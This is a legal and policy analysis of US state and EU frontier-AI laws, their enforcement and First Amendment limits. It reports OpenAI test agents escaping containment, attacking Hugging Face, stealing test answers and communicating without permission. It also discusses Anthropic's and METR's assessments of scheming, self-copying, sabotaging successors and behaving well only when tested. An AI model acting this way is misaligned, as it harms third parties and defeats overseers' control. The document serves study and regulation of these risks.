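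The code's weak point is that the developer both sets the criteria and decides whether it has met them. A lenient company could approve almost anything unless the AI Office challenged its reasoning. The code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, though OpenAI and Anthropic did. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, which requires them to evaluate these models and take measures to reduce systemic risk.

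The European rules may indirectly strengthen the American ones. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both California and the EU. If it does an assessment for Europe under that framework, the assessment also counts as "conducted pursuant to" its framework under SB 53, so OpenAI must summarize the results in its transparency report. California would then get evidence from an assessment that its own law did not require. A company could avoid this by writing separate frameworks for the two jurisdictions.

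Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits. An auditor can find a skipped test or an invented result without waiting for an employee to come forward. Such audits would address a complaint from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee. At the August hearing on the Hugging Face breach, she said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local.

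An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its framework can't add a test that the framework leaves out. If the company promised "appropriate" evaluations, the auditor may have little to check. Illinois will learn more if auditors can also criticize the framework itself.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute study of the three states' laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The EU code partly avoids that problem by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations without specifying which tests to use.

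### Anthropic's "low" risk and METR's review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its models as of 15 July. The assessment covered Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable unreleased model. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating but changed it to reflect uncertainty.

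#### How Anthropic argued for the rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is much closer to a safety case than anything SB 53 requires. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that appears across many situations, and an unknown kind that appears only in particular ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out how the company estimates the danger from each kind:

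risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic then argues that at least one factor is small in each case. For example, known misalignment certainly exists, but the company expects it to cause little catastrophic harm and thinks its safeguards would probably stop that harm.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A lack of traces is good evidence that a model isn't plotting only if the model couldn't plot without leaving them. Anthropic acknowledges this and lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities among the limitations of its assessment.

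Mowshowitz agrees that strong covert capabilities are probably absent for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble as reliably as it thinks. The company did not notice that its models had open internet access in some 141,000 test runs until it went back to check. Anthropic assessed eight specific routes to disaster, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or corrupting the training of its successors. Mowshowitz also objects that ruling these out is weak evidence about dangers the company hasn't thought of.

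#### What METR concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

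METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

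#### The same statement under two duties

Anthropic's statement that the risk was low would probably satisfy SB 53's truthfulness duty. The state would first have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading, but well-informed reviewers tended to agree with it. Even if it turned out to be wrong, a court would very likely find it reasonable, because Anthropic could point to a long argument, a list of limitations and a rating more cautious than the argument seemed to support.

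The state's best argument would concern the withheld examples. If the public version made the monitoring look stronger than Anthropic knew it to be, that part might be a half-truth. Anthropic could reply that it was protecting sensitive information and had disclosed other serious failures. The state would also have to show that the difference was material, which is harder when reviewers who saw the examples still agreed with the overall rating.

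A safety showing would be much harder to meet. Anthropic would have to persuade someone that the risk was acceptable, and METR's main criticism is that the evidence can't support that much confidence. An example with invented numbers shows why both judgments can be right. Suppose a regulator starts out 80 percent sure that the risk is low. A company would publish reassuring findings like these 90 percent of the time if the risk were low, and 60 percent of the time if it were high, because its methods often miss the problem. After reading the findings, the regulator should be

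(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 86 percent

sure that the risk is low. At 86 percent, "we think the risk is low" is an honest and reasonable thing to write. But a 14 percent chance that the risk is *not* low would be far too much for a regulator deciding whether to allow something that could kill thousands of people.

METR's agreement will also soon be out of date. If the models were safe mainly because they were weak, the conclusion does not carry over to stronger ones. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, a developer can honestly report good behavior that would not continue outside the test. This weakens both truthfulness duties and safety showings. METR (2026) had already raised the problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

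#### The limits of voluntary review

METR has reached similarly mixed verdicts on the danger of AI systems automating research and development. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 case did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was "very low". In November, with much more access, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

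If a developer puts such a threshold in its statutory framework, mistakenly claiming that its model is still below the threshold could breach the ban on misleading statements about compliance. The good-faith exception would probably protect the developer when competent people disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold, but it would not excuse a breach of the framework itself.

The November review also had a serious limit. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason and might even be good for safety, but the public has to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence. METR had access to this evidence because Anthropic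 chose to give it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to help oversee the company, had the power to request an external review of the August document but had not used it when Mowshowitz wrote about the assessment.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying developers' claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that the claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to confirm or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it.

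This is a problem for the "verify" half of "trust but verify", because a court can't easily find a claim false if nobody can determine what would make it true. Cotra's view doesn't fully support requiring a safety showing either, because she argues that regulators need shared technical standards and that the evidence for writing them does not exist yet. A duty to investigate and publish would fit her argument better than a duty to prove safety, but SB 53 imposes neither.

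### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Calvin said the state could have begun setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to prevent losses of control by now. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

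Wiener's claim is strongest on reporting. SB 1047 defined a reportable incident more broadly than SB 53 does, and it did not require that a model deceive anyone. An incident counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of one of the bill's listed disasters in any of several ways, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's technical controls. The breach fits both descriptions fairly well. OpenAI could still have argued that stealing test answers did not demonstrably make a disaster more likely, but its case would have been weaker than it is under SB 53.

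SB 1047 also had a shorter deadline of 72 hours after the developer learned of the incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. If the alarm on 27 June met that standard, the report would have been due on 30 June, more than two weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. But OpenAI's staff looked into that alarm and let the test continue, so they might not have recognized a reportable incident under any definition.

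The claim is weaker on prevention. SB 1047's main safety duties did not cover training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI was evaluating its models when they escaped, so the duty to assess the unreleased model for critical harms might not have started. The state could have argued that a hacking test with the safeguards off and poor containment was not a *reasonable* evaluation, but a court would probably have heard that argument only after the breach.

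Other provisions did apply from the start of training, and they required a developer to have cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. A shutdown switch is useful only if the developer knows that something is wrong, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. The protocol might have helped more if OpenAI had promised in it to stop any test in which agents communicated without permission, because the staff who saw the message board would then have had a clear instruction. A framework under SB 53 could contain the same promise.

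The audits are the hardest part to judge. They would have started only in 2026, so OpenAI's auditor might not have finished the first one by June. An auditor who visited in early June could have learned that agents were already reaching the internet and asked why the tests were still running, or could have only checked that the paperwork was complete.

Nobody can know how OpenAI would have behaved after 18 months under the stricter SB 1047. It might have built stronger test environments for fear of a lawsuit, or moved cautious engineers from testing to compliance. Companies might also have delayed the law by challenging it in court. The estimate of two years is plausible for audits, which California still doesn't require of these developers, but too high for incident reporting, since SB 53 took effect only one year after SB 1047 would have.

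## Free speech and federal limits on compelled disclosure

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly regulate what developers say, so a developer could challenge them under the First Amendment. Congress could also override both laws. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged either law in court, and Congress has not overridden them, but a pending case about AI training data could make a challenge much easier.

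### Lies, facts and opinions

A state has wide power to stop a company from deceiving its customers, somewhat less power to make the company publish facts about its product, and very little power to make it give an opinion on a contested question.

Courts protect business speech mainly because it informs the people who hear it. A state can therefore prohibit misleading advertisements, which don't inform anyone. Requiring a company to disclose a fact usually does inform people, and the company has only a weak interest in withholding it. An opinion is different because it belongs to the speaker. The Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that schools could not make children salute the flag, a kind of order lawyers call *compelled speech*.

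*Commercial speech* is, at its core, speech that proposes a sale. Courts disagree about how much further the category extends, and the answer often decides the case. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the tests courts apply to compelled disclosures.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
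| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose those possible costs in such ads.

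In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices about state services, including abortion, that California required in pregnancy clinics. Companies have since argued that almost any disputed subject is "controversial". Sokhansanj and Arnold recount that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a warning about cell phone radiation in 2019. But courts have rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A compulsory label reading "this model could cause a catastrophe" would face the same objection, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires one.

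### When a company describes its own conduct

Most of what AI companies say about catastrophic risk appears in blog posts, interviews and reports, not advertisements. California's leading case on statements like these is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered criticism of its suppliers' factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike, alleging that its account of wages and working conditions was false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate about globalization.

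The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Kasky. It treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was a business, was addressing actual or potential customers, and was making factual claims about its own operations to sell its products. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and the parties settled. *Kasky* therefore remains valid precedent in California, but a federal court might define commercial speech differently.

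Under *Kasky*, a developer engages in commercial speech when it tells customers its test environments are secure. Its chief executive's prediction that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 is probably not commercial speech, because it is not a factual claim about the company's operations.

### The closest cases

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that the reports were not commercial speech and that the law probably failed strict scrutiny. But Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the court suggested a state could require a company to disclose its *existing* moderation policies. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

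In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, another 2024 case, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on risks to children. California argued that the reports would stay confidential, but the court said the First Amendment still applied because the state was making businesses write down their opinions about harmful content.

The most useful ruling for SB 53 may be a recent one about the climate. On 9 November 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out the result:

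- Companies must still report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated these reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.
- California probably can't make companies report emissions from their suppliers and customers, because those emissions are other people's conduct.
- California probably can't require reports on climate-related financial risk. These involve predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, as well as judgments about how a company should respond.

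The ruling concerns only whether California can enforce the laws while the case continues. The deadline for requesting a rehearing was around 23 November, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), and the Supreme Court could also take the case.

*xAI v. Bonta* is the first of these cases to involve an AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is vague. In a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California answers that the summaries are "classic commercial speech".

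Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 on 4 March 2026. He found that the required summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models, but he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*. He warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November. Developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime.

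A win for xAI only on trade secrets or vagueness would do little damage to SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets, but a broad win on compelled speech could be very damaging. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups supporting California, who expects the state to win but worries that repeated requests for injunctions could make disclosure laws start and stop unpredictably. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief, which asks the court to apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about products.

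### The laws duty by duty

A developer would probably challenge particular duties as well as the whole of SB 53. If a court struck down one duty, the others could survive because SB 53 has a severability clause. The climate-emissions law is in a weaker position, since a trial judge must now decide whether the whole law falls with its rule on suppliers' emissions.

#### The ban on misleading statements

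The best challenge is that the ban applies to any statement about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, including legislative testimony and essays on public policy. These are often not commercial speech, even under *Kasky*, and the Constitution gives speakers more room for error in public debate. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court let Illinois sue fundraisers for deceiving donors, but it stressed that the state had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that they knew their statements were false. SB 53 can punish speakers for honest but careless statements, and they may even have to prove that a statement was reasonable to avoid liability.

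California can answer that most of the statements it would sue over are factual claims about a company's own products and tests. If those claims are misleading commercial speech, the First Amendment does not protect them. The good-faith exception also protects speakers more than the law Kasky used against Nike, which did not require him to show that Nike was at fault. To get the whole ban struck down, a developer would have to show that the ban's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which looks very hard. A court could more easily protect a particular essay or piece of testimony by requiring the state to prove a deliberate lie.

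The ban is therefore the safest of the public duties, although a challenger would have a real argument at its edges.

#### The framework

A developer's best argument against the framework is that California has chosen the topic and the vocabulary, as it did with hate speech in the law challenged in *X Corp.* A company whose leaders think loss of control is science fiction must still publish a document on how it assesses and manages that risk. By publishing it, the company seems to concede that the risk is worth managing.

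The state can reply that it asks only how the company operates. A company can write that it considers loss of control very unlikely and has adopted few safeguards against it. That makes the framework resemble the "existing" policies that the *X Corp.* panel thought a state could make companies disclose, though SB 53 also requires a company with no policy to write one. The lack of a minimum standard makes the framework weak as a safety rule but helps the state's free speech defense. The more a legislature dictated the company's assessment of the danger, the more the framework would look like the state's opinion published under the company's name.

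A framework is less closely tied to a sale than a product label is, so a court might still refuse to call it commercial speech. California could point out that customers use frameworks to choose between developers and investors use them to judge a company's risks. WilmerHale reports that the majority in the climate case compared emissions reports to "product warnings in capital markets".

#### Summaries of risk assessments

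The duty to provide these summaries is the most vulnerable of the four. An assessment of catastrophic risk is a prediction, often about an event that has never happened, and the court in the climate case objected to compulsory predictions. A developer could also cite *NetChoice* because, like the companies in that case, it would have to write about harms its product might cause.

California's best defense is to read its statute narrowly. A developer must summarize the assessments it has conducted under its framework and their results, which are facts about past events. Reporting that a model scored 61 percent is much closer to reporting last year's emissions than to forecasting lawsuits, and the developer doesn't have to add that the score is dangerous. The transparency report is also more closely tied to a sale than an emissions report is, because it accompanies the release of a particular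 model.

The defense is weaker when the result of an assessment is a judgment, such as Anthropic's rating of its misalignment risk as "low". A court might answer that the company made this judgment voluntarily and that the state asks only for a summary of it. The internal-use summaries are harder to defend as product information, because they can concern models that no customer will use. California would have to rely more on their role in regulation, and on the fact that the company sends them to an emergency office without publicly endorsing any message.

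#### Incident reports

After *NetChoice*, a developer can argue that confidential reports to the state are compelled speech too. The developer has to explain on the form why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. For an incident of deception, that means giving an opinion on whether it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which experts disagree about.

The defense is still strong. Governments have long required drug companies, airlines and chemical plants to report accidents, and a court that struck down SB 53's reporting requirement would endanger many of those rules. Most of what a developer must report is factual, including the date and a plain description of what happened. If a court objected to making developers explain why an incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, it could strike that item and keep the rest.

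#### What evidence the states would need

California may also have to prove that its disclosure duties work. In the climate case, the court credited studies showing that mandatory reporting had reduced companies' emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. Nobody has a similar figure for how much publishing a framework reduces catastrophic risk. The state would probably do better to argue that disclosure informs buyers and investors, an interest the court also accepted.

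The court also rejected the argument that the climate reports would prevent misleading speech, because California had not shown that companies routinely misled people. Similarly, in its SB 53 findings, the Legislature described developers' reporting as inconsistent and insufficient but did not accuse anyone of deception. If California proves in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company misled the public about escaped agents, the state will have better evidence for this argument.

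New York might have an easier time defending its law. Appeals from federal courts in New York go to the Second Circuit, which has applied *Zauderer* broadly. In 2009 that court let New York City require chain restaurants to post calorie counts, even though the restaurants disagreed with the city about how much calories matter. Ninth Circuit rulings would not bind the Second Circuit, though its judges would consider them.

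### Requiring a statement of safety, or prohibiting release

A law requiring companies to state that a model is safe would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than one requiring them to describe their methods. "We tested the model for six weeks" is a factual statement, while "The model does not pose an unreasonable risk" combines a prediction with a judgment about how much risk people should accept. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. Requiring companies to declare publicly that a model is safe would go against both recommendations.

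A state could reduce the problem by making the verdict part of an application for permission to sell. A drug company has to argue that its product is safe only if it wants to sell it, and courts treat that system mainly as regulation of commerce. The yearly compliance statement in SB 1047 partly resembled such an application. The developer would have sent it to the Attorney General, but no approval would have depended on it.

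A rule against releasing unsafe models would raise fewer questions about compelled speech, because it would tell developers what to do instead of what to say. A state can prohibit the sale of a car with bad brakes without raising First Amendment concerns. According to Morrison Foerster, the court in the climate case suggested that California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly. A direct prohibition can be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a disclosure requirement, though legislatures often choose disclosure because it seems milder.

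A developer could still argue that the model itself is speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit held that computer code is speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A state could apply the same reasoning to a model that helps people make weapons. The law on AI output is less settled. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech.

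If courts treated releasing a model as publishing speech, the burden of proof would become a constitutional question. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must prove a film is unprotected. Requiring a full safety showing would put the burden on the developer instead, so the requirement might be unconstitutional for a model that counted as speech. This argument would be strongest for a researcher who wanted to publish a model's weights, and fairly weak for a company selling access to an agent that writes software.

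### What Washington has done

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or *preempts*, conflicting state law. Congress has tried several times to preempt state AI laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) recounts that Congress removed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing these laws from a budget bill in July 2025, and that state attorneys general opposed an attempt to add preemption to the yearly defense bill in November.

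Two proposals from 2026 offered federal duties in exchange for limits on state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would bar states from making or enforcing, for three years, laws "targeting the development of AI models". Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that these developers would also face audits twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

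The Obernolte–Trahan draft would probably suspend most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It might not affect California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business and does not target AI development.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would go further on both federal safety rules and preemption of state law. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If it passed, California and New York could lose their truthfulness duties, but federal law would require something closer to a safety showing. Congress does not appear to have enacted either proposal by early December 2026.

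President Trump has tried to get around Congress with an executive order, issued on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the department did so on 9 January, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The order also asked officials to identify state laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges.

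So far, the department has opposed other state laws. In April it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on an injunction (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). In August the department supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

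Federal agencies could preempt state law too, but only with authority from Congress. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked whether state AI laws were effectively preventing companies from providing telecommunications services. In his order, Trump told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A week later, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied to the FCC's question that AI is an information service, which the FCC has no power to regulate. The commission does not appear to have adopted a disclosure standard, and the attorneys general would have a good argument against one.

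### When a federal rule can replace California's

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, if a defense agency's contract prohibited a developer from revealing how a model performed on a classified test, the developer could leave that result out of its transparency report. It would still have to publish the results that the contract did not cover.

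SB 53 also has a clause on equivalent federal rules for incident reporting, in section 22757.13 of the statute that AGORA reproduces. It works in three steps:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
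2. A developer tells Cal OES that it will follow the federal rule instead.
3. California treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard.

A designated federal rule doesn't have to require any report to California, so Cal OES could give up its own source of information by designating one. But a developer that opts in and then breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53. Because Cal OES may designate a guidance document, a developer could face a California penalty for ignoring federal advice that the federal government could not enforce. If the federal standard later becomes too weak, Cal OES must withdraw the designation.

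Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal rule yet. The clause covers only incident reporting, so even a strict federal reporting system would leave the framework and transparency report requirements and the ban on misleading statements in force unless Congress preempted them.
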